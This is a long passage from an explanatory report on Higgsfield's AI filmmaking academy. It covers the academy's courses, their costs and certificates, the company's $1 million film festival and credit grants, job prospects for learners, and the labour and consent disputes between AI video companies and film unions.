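| Starting positions in words | Kling 4.0 accepts up to 10 keyframes, which are pictures of set moments in the clip | Some descriptions of where people stand |
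| A written floor plan | 3D Jutsu builds an editable 3D scene with movable cameras | Much of the plan, for users willing to build the scene |
| The same voice description in every prompt | Intone keeps a character's voice the same between scenes | Repeated voice wording in simple talking scenes |
| Emotions as visible movements | Cinema Studio 4.0 has a wheel of emotions | Possibly some of the physical detail |

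The 3D tools look most promising for rooms. A door in a 3D model stays in the same wall when the camera moves, while describing the door in a prompt only makes that more likely. The "Hell Grind" directors were already building rough layouts in Blender for complicated scenes, and newer tools should make this practical for people who don't know Blender.

The emotion wheel is less convincing as a replacement. The film's team found that naming an emotion produced shallow acting, and choosing the name from a wheel may do the same. In Higgsfield's own shore scene, the emotion setting is grief beneath composure, but the prompt still specifies trembling tears and the exact moment one falls.

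Higgsfield's recommended structure for Seedance 2.5 still has separate sections for characters, location, first frame, camera, physics, light and sound, so the company apparently finds them useful with the newer model. A user moving from 2.0 to 2.5 could reasonably drop the crowded sheets first and keep the floor plan and timed actions until a simpler prompt works as well.

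## The academy's courses and what is free in them

Higgsfield Academy offers online courses that teach the film team's method and ways of making adverts and other short videos. It was already open in July 2026, although TheWrap reported an August launch. Higgsfield rebuilt it in August, and in October added a beginner course with different rules about tests and payment.

### Three versions in four months

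The Academy was running by 9 July, the date on Higgsfield's guide to making a short film in 4K. *Higgsfield Academy* (2026), published on 20 July by the Costa Rican news site La Prensa Libre, describes this version most fully. The Academy had two courses. "Getting Started with Cinema Studio" was for complete beginners and had 12 lessons, lasting about 27 minutes, with eight free generations. "The AI Filmmaking Pipeline" had 22 lessons, lasting about 58 minutes, with more than 50 free generations. The "Hell Grind" team taught the longer course. They were Higgsfield's own production team, although La Prensa Libre called them a well-known collective of AI filmmakers.

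The 58 minutes covered only the lessons. Higgsfield divided the longer course into three sections, each ending in a test with a pass mark of 80%. Learners also did practical tasks in Cinema Studio, and the software marked a task as complete only after detecting that the learner had done it. For the final project, they built a location, a character and a prop for a film of their own, then directed one finished Seedance shot that used all three.

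The course presents filmmaking as a fixed sequence. In Higgsfield's *The pipeline, end to end*, the learner writes a brief with Claude, sets up the project's folders and names, generates and approves the images, and only then tests them in Seedance. If the test fails, the learner returns to the earliest step that could have caused the fault. For example, the learner makes a better location image if a room loses its shape, or a better character sheet if a face changes. Rewriting the prompt helps only when the images are good but the action is wrong. This is useful advice for beginners, who tend to reword the prompt whatever the problem is.

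Some of the marks probably depended on knowing Higgsfield's house rules. The company calls its naming standards and choice of models opinionated, and tells learners they may disagree once they can explain why a rule exists.

The redesign that Higgsfield logged in early August replaced these courses after about a month of known use. Each new course plays like a YouTube guide cut into short sections. Prompts pop up in the corner as the presenter mentions them, and a side panel keeps them for later. On the rebuilt front page, Higgsfield promises a quiz and a practical step after every section, and features four filmmaking courses:

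| Course | Level | Sections | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster 4K | Intermediate | 10 | 40 minutes |
| Build an Ultra-Realistic Short Film in 4K | Intermediate | 19 | 33 minutes |
| Make an AI Animated Short | Intermediate | 11 | 17 minutes |
| Add AI VFX to Real Footage | Advanced | 11 | 12 minutes |

The sections are very short. In the visual effects course, a learner who did everything would stop for a quiz and an exercise about once a minute.

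None of the four August courses is for beginners. Higgsfield later added a beginner course, "AI Creation: First Steps", which appears in its log between entries dated 13 and 21 October. It has an introduction and seven lessons, each with PDF materials, and lasts 1 hour 42 minutes, the same as the four August courses combined.

### Blockbuster 4K, lesson by lesson

The full title of this August course is "Blockbuster 4K: The AI Filmmaking Pipeline", which makes it easy to confuse with the retired July course. The August course follows the making of one short film. Higgsfield's *Blockbuster 4K* lists the lessons, and Barova's written tutorial, *Make Viral AI Short Films With This Exact Workflow*, supplies prompts and files for what appears to be the same film.

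Lesson 1 shows the finished film, in which one hero passes through several different worlds. In lesson 2, the learner writes a script with Claude.

Lesson 3 covers the assets. Barova makes rough versions in Soul Cinema, because a simple prompt there gives plenty of variety, then cleans them up in GPT Image 2. The pirate ship needs a front view and a rear view on one sheet to give the video model a reference for both. Barova then edits the same picture to make the enemy ship, opening the sails, turning them black and adding a skull.

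Lesson 4 introduces the skill that writes the prompts. The learner installs it in Claude, attaches the script and the asset sheets, and lists the assets under the names they have in Higgsfield. Barova's list has 34 assets, including five versions of the hero: the pirate, the desert wanderer, the jungle explorer, the explorer with torn trousers and the man at home.

The next five lessons go through the scenes:

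- Lesson 5 is set in the captain's cabin and includes a talking parrot. For the opening, a single generation contains four camera views. The hero searches a desk, finds a treasure map and studies it, then a crewman bursts in with the news that they have sighted an island. The prompt for this one clip is more than 1,000 words long.
- Lesson 6 covers a sea battle and the hero's escape overboard.
- Lesson 7 is a desert chase. The assets include a rider in black robes and an ostrich with goggles and a saddle.
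- Lesson 8 moves to a jungle, which needs three separate locations as well as a spider, a macaque and a jaguar.
- Lesson 9 has the twist and the dialogue scenes. The assets for this part are an apartment, seen from three angles, and the hero's little sister.

Lesson 10 shows the whole film again and reviews the process.

A learner can watch all this in 40 minutes, but remaking the film would take far longer. Making the assets alone would be a lot of work for one person. The course better suits someone who studies one scene and then builds a smaller one.

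Editing gets little attention in the courses. Higgsfield lists choosing and assembling the best takes among the skills taught, but no lesson has editing, sound or music in its title. In the published prompts, Barova asks only for real-world sound and leaves the music for the edit, so a learner who follows them still has to add it.

Much of the teaching was also available outside the Academy. Barova links to a full video version on YouTube, and Higgsfield describes Blockbuster 4K as one 40-minute tutorial divided into chapters. Compared with an ordinary video, the Academy mainly adds quizzes, exercises and easy-to-copy prompts.

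### An entry from the prompt bank

The rebuilt Academy also has a prompt bank with ready-made wording for common techniques, including 46 camera examples. Some entries are good short lessons in film vocabulary, such as those for the zoom and the dolly in, which beginners often confuse. In the zoom entry, only the lens changes, so the background keeps its size relative to the person. In the dolly in entry, the camera moves forward and nearby objects slide past the edges of the frame.

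The dolly zoom combines a camera move with a zoom. In the bank's version, the camera moves from 6 metres away to 2.5 metres while the lens widens from an 18-degree view to an 84-degree view. The person's head must stay exactly the same size while the background stretches into the distance. The prompt also forbids panning, tilting and handheld shake. The distances and angles are in square brackets so that users can change them.

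The suggested numbers don't keep the head the same size, however. At 6 metres, an 18-degree view covers a strip of the scene about 1.9 metres wide. At 2.5 metres, an 84-degree view covers about 4.5 metres, so with a real camera the head would shrink to about 42% of its starting size. To keep its size constant, the lens would have to widen to only about 42 degrees, or the camera would have to finish about 1.1 metres from the person.

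The prompt is still useful to copy, because a video model doesn't have to work out the geometry, and Seedance may produce the right effect by following the instruction about the head. But the figures would give the wrong shot on a film set or with the virtual camera in a 3D program, so the prompt is a poor way to learn optics.

### Learning to spot slop

Adil Alimzhanov, Higgsfield's content lead and the presenter of its YouTube videos, wants new users to learn to recognise slop before almost anything else. He told TheWrap that the signs include skin that is too smooth, light that is too perfect and faces that are too symmetrical. Viewers may not be able to name the fault, he said, but they sense it and lose interest in the story. He trains people by showing them many pictures and having them find what is wrong.

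The July course turned this into an exercise. Higgsfield's *Spot the slop* names four signs, mostly to do with places and objects:

| Sign | What it looks like | What happens in video |
|---|---|---|
| Light with no transitions | Flat black areas where a shadow should fade gradually | The harsh shadows spread to the characters |
| Broken but plausible objects | Crates or railings that almost make sense | They turn to mush and multiply |
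| Breaks in local logic | Rain in only one corner of the frame | The model carries on the mistake |
| Oily textures | Surfaces that look soapy and lose their material | Reflections crawl |

The learner gets two pictures of locations, each with four faults. Before clicking on a fault, they are supposed to predict the damage it would do later. A marker appears only if they click close enough to the fault. The exercise is meant to teach learners to reject bad images before paying to turn them into video.

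The lesson also describes the usual faults of two image models from other companies. Google's Nano Banana Pro makes everything too straight and evenly lit, and it exaggerates changes, so that asking for graffiti on one wall produces graffiti all over the location. GPT Image 2 tends to sharpen everything, give the picture a yellow tint and keep the background in focus when it should blur. The lesson doesn't list the usual faults of Higgsfield's own Soul Cinema, although Soul Cinema made both of the faulty pictures in the exercise.

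Knowing that an image has four faults makes them easier to find, but a filmmaker checking a new image doesn't know whether it has any and may reject a good one. La Prensa Libre describes a separate practice game that is closer to this task, because players swipe through pictures and decide which are slop and which are clean.

Still images also can't prepare people for the faults that reviewers disliked most in "Hell Grind", such as the orphans' identical laughter and the wandering accent. A later course on judging AI film demonstrations covers more of this. Its 11 lessons include checking a face under strain, a fight's choreography and the layout of a scene, according to the final lesson, Higgsfield's *Name the trade-off*.

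### What earns a certificate

The July certificate required the most work. Learners had to pass the section tests, complete the practical tasks and finish the final project. They could add the certificate to LinkedIn, and anyone could verify it online.

In July, that certificate was also required to apply for the Filmmaker Grant, which offered 100,000 credits and two weeks of live training. Applicants had to submit their best work, made with any tool, including a camera, and post publicly about why they wanted the grant. Higgsfield later dropped the certificate requirement. Its *Grants* program now offers up to 200,000 credits with no application, and the company's creative team chooses from projects published on the site. This is simpler, but people now have to make good work on Higgsfield before they can get help paying for it.

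It is less clear whether the academy has offered a free certificate since the August rebuild. TheWrap reported that people could become "certified" for free, but Higgsfield's new front page, which mentions quizzes and exercises, doesn't mention a certificate. TheWrap may have been describing the July arrangements, or the certificate may have appeared only inside some courses.

First Steps has a certificate again, with much looser requirements. Learners submit homework from their own generations, which must be no more than three days old. Nobody grades it, so a learner who submits a poor clip for every task can still finish. The certificate shows that someone completed the exercises, while the July version also required some knowledge and a finished shot. An employer who sees "Higgsfield Academy" on a profile would need to check which course it refers to.

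### What costs nothing

The August courses are free to watch, and the prompts and the "Hell Grind" project files are free to read. The prompt bank shows its camera prompts in full, and learners can download skills and assets from the courses. They can learn a great deal about how an AI film works without making any clips.

Practicing usually costs money. A "Recreate" button next to each prompt takes the user to Higgsfield's tools, where each run normally uses credits. The July courses, however, came with 50 free generations, which let people make mistakes without paying. Fifty ten-second Seedance clips would have cost $150 at the model's list price, but many of the free generations were presumably still images, so they were worth less than that.

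First Steps has no comparable allowance. Its homework is required and needs an active subscription and credits, according to the FAQ on Higgsfield's landing page for the course, *Learn AI video from zero*. Higher up, the same page says "Everything you need is inside. Nothing to buy."

Higgsfield also says there that anyone can watch all the lessons for free, but that learners need a subscription to unlock the later ones. These claims contradict each other in their ordinary sense. The product log confirms that each required task unlocks the next lesson. Someone without a subscription can probably watch the introduction and at least one lesson before getting stuck at the first required task, so "free to start" would be more accurate.

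The three-day limit on homework also affects paying customers, because someone who has suitable clips from last month still has to generate new ones. The tasks, such as a short video, a product photo and an advert, look small, so a learner who watches the course in one go and does the homework promptly could probably finish within one month's subscription.

A second possible cost of the July filmmaking course was Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that lets Claude work with files on a computer. Learners needed it from the second lesson onward, and anyone without access would have had to arrange it separately.

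### A budget for a two-minute film

If a learner finishes the courses and makes a film of 12 ten-second shots, ten attempts per shot would produce 120 clips, or 20 minutes of generated video.

Frequent offers change what Higgsfield's credits cost, so Seedance 2.0's spring list price of $0.30 per second gives only a rough guide, for video at up to 720p:

| Attempts per shot | Clips | Video generated | Cost |
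|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 4 minutes | $72 |
| 10 | 120 | 20 minutes | $360 |
| 64 | 768 | 128 minutes | $2,304 |

The first row matches the one or two attempts OpenAI reported for marketing clips, and the last row uses the ratio from the first 25 minutes of "Hell Grind". Ten attempts is reasonable for a quiet story with one or two characters but too few for a sword fight.

A hundred attempts at still images of characters, rooms and props, at perhaps ten cents each, would add $10. Music, editing software and a Claude subscription could each add to the cost.

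Giving every shot exactly ten attempts is a poor plan. At the film directors' success rate of about one clip in six, the learner would have only about a 12% chance of getting all 12 shots, and on average two would be missing.

Sharing the attempts between shots works much better. If the learner stops as soon as a clip is usable and saves the remaining attempts for harder shots, 120 clips are enough about 98% of the time. The average would be 72 clips, or $216. A beginner will probably do worse than the film's directors, so the rest of the $360 is worth keeping in reserve.

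Higgsfield recommends 4K in its July guide because small details hold together better, but in its beginner's guide to Seedance 2.0 it tells users to check a prompt at 720p before spending credits on 1080p. A learner can follow both by testing at low resolution and switching to high resolution only for the final version. With Seedance 2.0, however, the high-resolution version is a new generation and may not match the test clip, so the learner also needs credits for a few extra attempts.

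The work takes time as well as money. OpenAI says a typical generation takes two to five minutes, so 120 clips would take four to ten hours if run one after another. A user can also run several at once and write the next prompt while waiting.

A film of this length would cost $1,000 at the rate Mashrabov quoted to Asplund, and about $10,600 at the per-minute cost of "Hell Grind". The $360 budget is lower because it leaves out labour and assumes a simple film.

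### Why Higgsfield gives lessons away

De Silva told TheWrap that filmmakers should be able to use what they already know about cameras, lenses, lighting and sets when they work with AI. Many of the lessons support this. They come from people who have made films with the tools, and they give specific reasons for rules that beginners would otherwise have to discover at their own expense.

Some of the advice reduces Higgsfield's sales of credits. According to the July course, people who start generating too early end up rewording the same prompt ten times instead of thinking through the shot once. The slop exercise has students stop before animating a bad image. A company interested only in selling credits would have no short-term reason to teach either habit.

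The courses still have a clear commercial purpose. In First Steps, learners do the exercises with Higgsfield's tools, using models and settings that Higgsfield chooses. This makes the first lesson easier, but a learner who never compares services has little basis for deciding whether a competitor would be cheaper or better. By the time learners finish, they have a subscription, saved work and some practice with the interface, which make leaving less convenient.

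Learners can also become advertisers for Higgsfield. The company encourages them to share the First Steps certificate, and the course's landing page promotes a partnership programme that offers selected creators a free plan and help growing their audiences. Since August, Higgsfield has also run an affiliate scheme that pays users up to 25% commission, for up to 12 months, on subscriptions bought through their links. Every applicant for the July grant also had to publish a post that named it.

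Most of the academy's material teaches something useful while also helping Higgsfield recruit customers. Customers who get good results are also more likely to keep paying. But Higgsfield has little reason to teach people when they would be better off using another company's model or shooting a scene with a camera.

Between July and October, Higgsfield's courses shifted towards recruiting customers. In July, Higgsfield gave learners free generations and made them pass tests. In October, it required a subscription for the homework and stopped checking the quality of the work. It may have had good reasons for these changes, because free generations are expensive to provide and tests put beginners off.

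### How other courses compare

Most alternatives charge for teaching. Sundance Collab's *Navigating AI in Filmmaking (On Demand)*, from the Sundance Institute's online school, is a recorded version of a live class, sold at a lower price so more people can take it. Its eight modules focus on how AI can support a filmmaker's own ideas, and they include material on law and ethics. Sundance doesn't sell a video model, so it has less interest in which one its students choose.

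Curious Refuge, an online school for AI filmmakers, is more independent than Higgsfield but still has ties to the industry. Its *Advanced AI Filmmaking Course* names Google, Microsoft and Adobe, which all make AI tools, among the companies the school's chief executive, Caleb Ward, has worked with. The school's *AI Filmmaking*, from 2025, lists two lessons on visual storytelling, one on ethics, one on the law and a comparison of online tools with those that run on a user's own computer.

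A university course may still require students to pay for software. The University of North Florida offers one that goes from script to finished short film and includes motion capture and computer-generated effects. Students need subscriptions to the video generator Runway and the image generator Midjourney. They also have to complete an introductory course or get the instructor's approval.

| Course | Main cost to the learner | Connection with toolmakers |
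|---|---|---|
| Higgsfield, August courses | Nothing to watch; credits to practise | Taught by the company selling the tools |
| Higgsfield, First Steps | Subscription and credits | Taught by the company selling the tools |
| Sundance Collab | Course fee | No video model of its own to sell |
| Curious Refuge | Course fee | Chief executive has worked with several |
| University of North Florida | Course fee and two subscriptions | Requires products from two companies |

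Higgsfield is the cheapest option for someone who only wants to watch. It may also be the cheapest for someone who wants to practise, since students on the other courses also have to pay for generations unless their fee includes them. Those students mainly get a wider view for the extra money.

The difference is clearest on legal questions. No lesson title in Blockbuster 4K mentions copyright or consent, and neither do the July lessons named in Higgsfield's course map. This is a serious omission for someone planning to sell a film, because they could learn to put a real person's face on a character sheet without learning what permission they need.

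Universities can also spend more time on why a filmmaker would make something. *Rethinking Filmmaking Education Through Generative AI* (2026), an interview published by the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH, describes a course that treats AI as a place to experiment, with teachers leading the work. The educator interviewed wants students to check sources and understand historical and cultural context, and warns them, "Do not mistake prompting for authorship or filmmaking." Higgsfield's July course had a similar slogan about learning to make films rather than just generations, but its lessons were mostly about production.

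Someone who has never made a film could start with Higgsfield's free videos, then spend the savings on a course about writing or editing. An experienced director needs such a course less and could go straight to the lessons on assets and camera prompts.

### Evidence of what learners gain

Higgsfield says that more than 100,000 creators are learning at the Academy, or about 0.3% of Higgsfield's more than 32 million users. The figure doesn't show how many finished a course, and it may include people who watched only a few minutes.

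No independent evidence was found that the courses improve people's films. TheWrap's report on the Academy includes no results from students, only interviews with people who work for Higgsfield.

Higgsfield could have measured the results of the July course, because it had test scores and a finished shot from everyone who completed it. The pass rate would show how hard the course was, and the shots would show what graduates could do. First Steps collects homework without grading it, so a high completion rate could mean good teaching or easy tasks.

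A better test would compare Academy graduates with people who spent the same time watching ordinary YouTube tutorials. Both groups would receive the same script and number of credits, and judges who didn't know who had taken the course would rate the films. The test would also record how many credits each person used, because one of the method's main promises is fewer wasted attempts.

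## Contests, certificates and film work after the launch

A learner who finished one of the August courses could use the method straight away in the Higgsfield Global Film Festival, an online contest for short AI films that opened on 10 August with $1 million in prizes. Smaller contests and grants followed in the autumn, most of them paid in credits.

### The festival's rules

Higgsfield's official rules (Higgsfield, 2026) allowed anyone aged 18 or over with a Higgsfield account to enter any number of films, alone or in a team of up to four. Each film had to last at least three minutes. Entry was free and required no subscription, although Lang (2026) wrote in *Pixar Co-Founder Ed Catmull Joins Jury For GenAI Film Competition* that entrants had to be subscribers.

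Making a contest film usually cost money. At Seedance's list price, three minutes of video costs $54 if every clip works on the first attempt, or $540 with ten attempts per shot. Entrants had to generate all their AI images and video in a dedicated Cinema Studio project, so they couldn't use a cheaper service. They could save money by building scenes by hand in ordinary software such as Blender.

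The sound had to come from AI as well. Higgsfield banned recorded voices, live instruments and music composed by people, even the entrant's own. It also banned the face or voice of any real person, including the entrant, even with that person's consent. "Dreams of Violets", the AI film about Iran, would have broken these rules because its maker voiced the characters himself, and it might also have broken a ban on political statements. "Hell Grind" would have had trouble with the ban on real faces, since Roco's looks come from a Higgsfield employee. But the rules let entrants use official Higgsfield material freely and gave "Hell Grind" as an example. This permission is clearer than the one in the August funding announcement, though it applies only to festival films.

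The ban on real people spared Higgsfield from checking thousands of consent forms. Together with the rule on sound, it also prevented entrants from hiring an actor, singer or composer to perform in the film. A team could still include a writer, an editor or a 3D artist.

Higgsfield (2026) originally set a deadline of 3 September in its guide for entrants, which gave them 24 days to make a film. Entries closed on 16 September instead, which gave them 37 days.

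Entrants kept the copyright in their films but gave Higgsfield a permanent, free licence to use them in its marketing, including paid advertisements. ContentGrip's *Higgsfield’s US$1M film festival turns creators into its next growth channel* notes that the licence covers every entry that met the requirements, so the prize money also buys Higgsfield a library of marketing material. Each entrant had to post the film publicly on social media with Higgsfield's watermark. The company said the most common reason for rejecting an otherwise strong entry was that it had been posted from a private account.

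Entrants also agreed to cover Higgsfield against legal claims over their films, while Higgsfield capped its liability to each entrant at $10,000, not counting any prize it owed. These terms could be costly for an entrant whose invented hero resembles a studio's character.

### Entries, jury and winners

The festival drew 67,223 entries from 176 countries, and 126 films reached the final, according to Tóth's *67 ezer nevezésből jutott döntőbe egy magyar AI-film egy nemzetközi filmfesztiválon* (2026). Higgsfield's previous contest, for action scenes, had 8,752 entries and $500,000 in prizes, according to Advanced Television's *AI film contest data points to industry living alongside Hollywood* (2026). The prize money doubled while entries rose nearly eightfold, so the average prize money per entry fell from $57 to $15.

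About one entry in 530 reached the shortlist, and one in 4,800 won a prize. A skilled filmmaker had better odds, but few people could expect to recover $540 in generation costs. Entering the festival made more sense for someone who wanted a deadline and a finished film to show.

Higgsfield may have recovered the prize money from the entrants. If every entry contained three minutes of Seedance video at list price, with no failed attempts, the clips would have cost $3.6 million. Entrants could have spent much more than that, because most films need several attempts per shot, or much less, because some used cheaper models, free credits or hand-made 3D scenes. Higgsfield also keeps only part of what it charges.

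At three minutes each, that many films would run for about 3,360 hours. To watch them all in the 22 days Higgsfield allowed for screening, 19 people would each have had to watch for eight hours a day, weekends included. The company postponed the results from early October to the end of the month to allow more time for review. It probably removed incomplete entries first, and the screeners may not have watched every remaining film to the end.

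The jury chose from a shortlist of 126 films. Up to 50 places went to films that entrants had published while still working on them, ranked by support from other users. Higgsfield's creative team chose the other films, at least 76 in all. Only paying customers could vote for the community places, and Higgsfield didn't disclose how it weighed votes against followers and comments.

Four filmmakers made up the jury. Edwin Catmull co-founded Pixar and later ran Walt Disney Animation Studios. Phedon Papamichael was the cinematographer on "Ford v Ferrari", Paul W. S. Anderson directed "Resident Evil", and Alex Proyas directed "The Crow" and "I, Robot". They judged entries on directing and storytelling, visual craft, sound and editing, and originality.

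Catmull's presence was especially useful to Higgsfield because, according to Lang, it let the company link its product directly to Pixar's computer animation. Lang doubts that outsiders will accept the comparison, or that artists will benefit as much from AI tools as they did from computer animation. Computer animation created large new departments of animators and technicians, whereas Higgsfield promotes its tools partly on how few people they need.

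First prize was $500,000, half of the total. Second prize was $200,000, third was $100,000, and ten honourable mentions received $10,000 each. The remaining $100,000 was the Audience Choice award. Higgsfield gave every user on a paid plan up to five votes for this award and counted a vote only if the user had watched the film to the end. Requiring a paid plan made it harder to cheat with fake accounts, but an entrant's friends also had to be paying customers to vote.

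Higgsfield announced the winners in a YouTube premiere and lists them on the festival's website. Its log entry about the results lists the jurors and prizes but not the winning filmmakers. The finalists included "ROAR", a short film by Donát Sisák of Hungary.

For a learner, the winners' previous experience is worth checking. If the top three had directed adverts for ten years, their success would be weak evidence that a beginner could do the same after 40 minutes of lessons. White (2026) says in *AI Film Contest Data Points to Where the Future of Cinema* that the prizes in the earlier contest went to "independent creators", but that term covers both beginners and experienced freelancers.

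### Rewards for working in public

Under the rules, every eligible entry became public after the deadline, along with its prompts, images and generation history. Students may find these entries more useful than the "Hell Grind" files, because a three-minute film by one person is much easier to follow from start to finish than a team's 115,451 records. They can also compare how dozens of people handled the same problem, such as a conversation between two characters.

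Entrants could also share their work earlier by turning on Higgsfield's Open-Source Mode, which showed each prompt and clip on the project's page as the entrant made it. Other users could copy and adapt the prompts for free, but only to generate work on Higgsfield, and they couldn't reuse the clips. Entrants could later turn the mode off, but they couldn't stop people who had already used a prompt from continuing to use it.

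Higgsfield's *Global Film Festival* offered entrants who published early up to 100,000 credits for a single project, with no application. The credits expired two days before the final deadline, and entrants couldn't transfer them to another film.

"Hell Grind" had a budget of 10 million credits and a reported computing cost of $400,000, or about four cents per credit. At that rate, which changes with the plan and frequent discounts, the main rewards were worth roughly this much:

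| Programme | Largest reward | Approximate value | What the creator provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Film Festival | Cash | $500,000 | A film of at least three minutes, its prompts and history |
| Festival grants | 100,000 credits | $4,000 | A public project in progress |
| Grants for open projects | 200,000 credits | $8,000 | An open project with at least one minute of video |
| Discord members' contest | 50,000 credits | $2,000 | A video of up to a minute, with its prompt and settings |
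| Weekly Challenge | 30,000 credits | $1,200 | A film of exactly two minutes |
| Iman Gadzhi contest | Cash | $5,000 | A film, advert or meme about an investor |

The Weekly Challenge is the best fit for a learner. Higgsfield moved it from the chat service Discord to its own site in October and opened it to free accounts. Each week focuses on one technique, and the first challenge was to tell a story in a single continuous camera move. The narrow brief makes practice easier because entrants can compare different solutions to the same task. Third prize is 10,000 credits, worth about $400, slightly more than the cost of making a two-minute film with ten attempts per shot.

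The Gadzhi contest was closer to advertising work, unpaid for entrants who didn't win a prize. They had to make something about Iman Gadzhi's investment in Higgsfield, with him in the lead role, and post it on Instagram. Five of the ten prizes went to the posts with the most engagement.

Winners can use credits to make another film, but not to cover living expenses such as rent. Credits also expire (after 90 days in the Weekly Challenge), so winners have to start their next project on Higgsfield soon to use them.

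Higgsfield launched a support programme, Higgsfield Talent, along with the festival results. The company's creative team selects the filmmakers. The announcement doesn't mention fees or contracts, so it is too early to treat a place in the programme as a job.

### Whether the training leads to paid work

There is little evidence on whether employers value a Higgsfield certificate. Higgsfield's course pages and TheWrap's report on the Academy give no figures for graduates who found work. The October certificate involves no grading, so it doesn't show how skilled its holder is.

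An open project is much better evidence than a certificate or an ordinary showreel, because an employer can watch the film, read the prompts and count the attempts behind each shot. Two applicants may have equally attractive showreels, but if one needed 10 attempts per shot and the other 60, the first will probably be cheaper to employ. Applicants should keep a copy outside Higgsfield in case the company takes the project page offline.

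The most likely employers are the agencies and marketing teams that already buy Higgsfield's tools. Clients may expect low prices and very short schedules, as pjace's rushed studio advert suggests. AI feature films offer far fewer jobs, and some people worked on both of Higgsfield's.

Higgsfield's earlier contest, *Make Your Action Scene*, offered a more direct way to meet employers. The judges who commented on the winning films included pjace, who runs an AI studio, and Jason Zada of the AI advertising agency Secret Level. Zada praised the realism and camera choices in "CUPID", which won second prize and $100,000. An agency could well remember such a film when it next needs a director. The August jury was more famous, but a beginner is less likely to get a first job from a juror like the former president of Disney Animation.

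Advanced Television reports, based on information from Higgsfield, that winners of the earlier contest put their prize money into new productions. A $100,000 prize can finance another AI film, but financing a film is different from getting hired, and the winners' new productions don't show what happened to the more than 8,700 entrants who didn't win.

Other prizes are open to people with these skills. A Latvian filmmaker won €400,000 at an AI film festival in Kazakhstan in October (Euronews, *Latvian filmmaker wins AI film Grand Prix in Kazakhstan*, 2026). But the Manchester Animation Festival, whose short film award can qualify the winner for the Oscars, will refuse films made with generative AI from its 2027 call for entries (Lang, *Manchester Animation Festival Bans GenAI Films, Awards ‘In Waves’*, 2026). Someone who wants a career in animation would therefore benefit from having some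 work made without AI.

On this evidence, the training is easiest to justify for people who already work in a related field. An agency editor can soon use the method in paid work. Someone with no film experience gets a useful introduction, but paying for months of credits in the hope of a job would be a large risk.

### The two positions on film labour

De Silva, Higgsfield's co-founder, told TheWrap that machines would not be "a substitute for humans" because "art doesn't exist without a storyteller". He said the tools let creators realise their talent "at a tiny fraction of what it used to cost".

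Even if both parts of this are true, many people in film would still lose work. De Silva's argument applies to the person with the story, usually the writer or director. A conventional film also employs electricians, drivers, make-up artists, set builders and extras. "Hell Grind" needed none of these workers, and their pay is a large part of the cost that AI removes.

The usual reply is that cheaper production will lead to more films, and it could help people like Zholdaskali, who waited ten years to make his first feature. But if a large conventional production takes about 67 times as much labour as "Hell Grind", replacing the work lost with each one would take about 67 AI films of that size.

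The calculation applies only when an AI film replaces a conventional one. "Hell Grind" probably didn't, because nobody was offering its makers $50 million. "The Cully Hill Boys", a comedy about rappers on a stolen boat, is more worrying for film workers because it could have been shot with cameras, and its $2 million budget is realistic for an independent film. At least half of that budget went on computing, whereas a conventional shoot would have spent most of it on cast, crew and suppliers.

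The unions object over consent and pay as well as jobs. In 2025 SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, accused the makers of Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress", of "using stolen performances to put actors out of work". In February 2026 it condemned Seedance 2.0 over videos that used union members' faces and voices without permission.

Actors and writers won protections after their strikes in 2023. Under the actors' agreement, a studio needs a performer's consent to make and use a digital copy of them, and has to pay for it. The writers' agreement prevents studios from treating AI text as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI. Both agreements were due to expire by the end of June 2026, so anyone signing a contract now should ask their union about the current terms.

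Under the 2024 agreement between the film crews' union, IATSE, and the studios, which runs until July 2027, an employer can't require workers to write AI prompts in a way that displaces other workers covered by the agreement. A set designer at a studio could therefore refuse to write prompts that would replace a colleague.

These agreements bind only the employers that sign them. They would not normally cover a small team generating a film in Almaty or someone working alone at home. The protections are strongest at the large studios, but many AI films so far have been made elsewhere.

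The four performers in "The Cully Hill Boys" licensed their likenesses, which at least partly meets the unions' demand for consent. Those licenses don't settle the complaint about training, because the model may have learned to generate human movement from thousands of other performers who never agreed to it and weren't paid.

### Job losses before and after AI

Film employment was falling before AI video was good enough to replace a shoot. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 142,000 people worked in film in Los Angeles County at the end of 2022, and about 100,000 two years later. Video models in 2023 mostly made silent clips a few seconds long, and Seedance 2.0 didn't appear until 2026.

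Falling production explains much of the decline. The television network FX counted 599 scripted series released in America in 2022 and 516 in 2023. Streaming companies had been cutting their spending, and the strikes then stopped most production for months. AI was one of the issues in those strikes, so it had some effect on employment even then, but through the dispute rather than by replacing workers.

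The Los Angeles figures also include work that moved to other states and countries with lower wages or better tax incentives. A job that moves to London or Budapest still exists, but the person who did it in Los Angeles has lost it. "Hell Grind" combined AI with relocation, since a San Francisco company made it largely in Kazakhstan.

None of this rules out larger losses from AI since 2024. The three causes should leave different traces in the data:

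- If studios are making fewer films, jobs should fall in most places and most trades.
- If work is moving, losses in Los Angeles should match gains somewhere else.
- If AI is replacing people, the trades it can imitate, such as storyboards, visual effects and voice work, should fall everywhere, and faster than trades like driving or lighting on the shoots that remain.

Separating these causes would require job figures by trade from several countries, not a count of all film jobs in one city. The figures would have to include freelancers, who do much of the work in film and often don't appear in payroll statistics.

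### Facts and values

Evidence could settle some of the disagreements between Higgsfield and the unions, including whether cheap production leads mainly to additional films or to replacements for conventional ones, and who gets the work. Entries to Higgsfield's contests came from well over 100 countries, and Advanced Television highlights Mumbai and São Paulo as alternatives to Los Angeles. AI may create opportunities for people who never had access to the film industry while removing jobs from those who did. Total film employment worldwide could then look healthy despite severe losses among crews in California.

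Better data would not settle the argument about consent. Even if AI doubled the number of people earning a living from film, an actor whose performances helped train the model without permission could still fairly object, just as a homeowner can object to a stranger who uses the spare room but does no damage. De Silva's argument about storytellers doesn't address this objection.

They also disagree about how much film jobs matter apart from the finished film. Someone trying to get a story onto the screen sees a crew of 200 mainly as an expense that could stop the film from being made, while the crew see a trade they spent years learning, with colleagues, health insurance and a pension. Learners can take Higgsfield's courses without taking a side, but they will have to decide when a client asks them to generate a background crowd or a narrator's voice that people could have been paid to provide.
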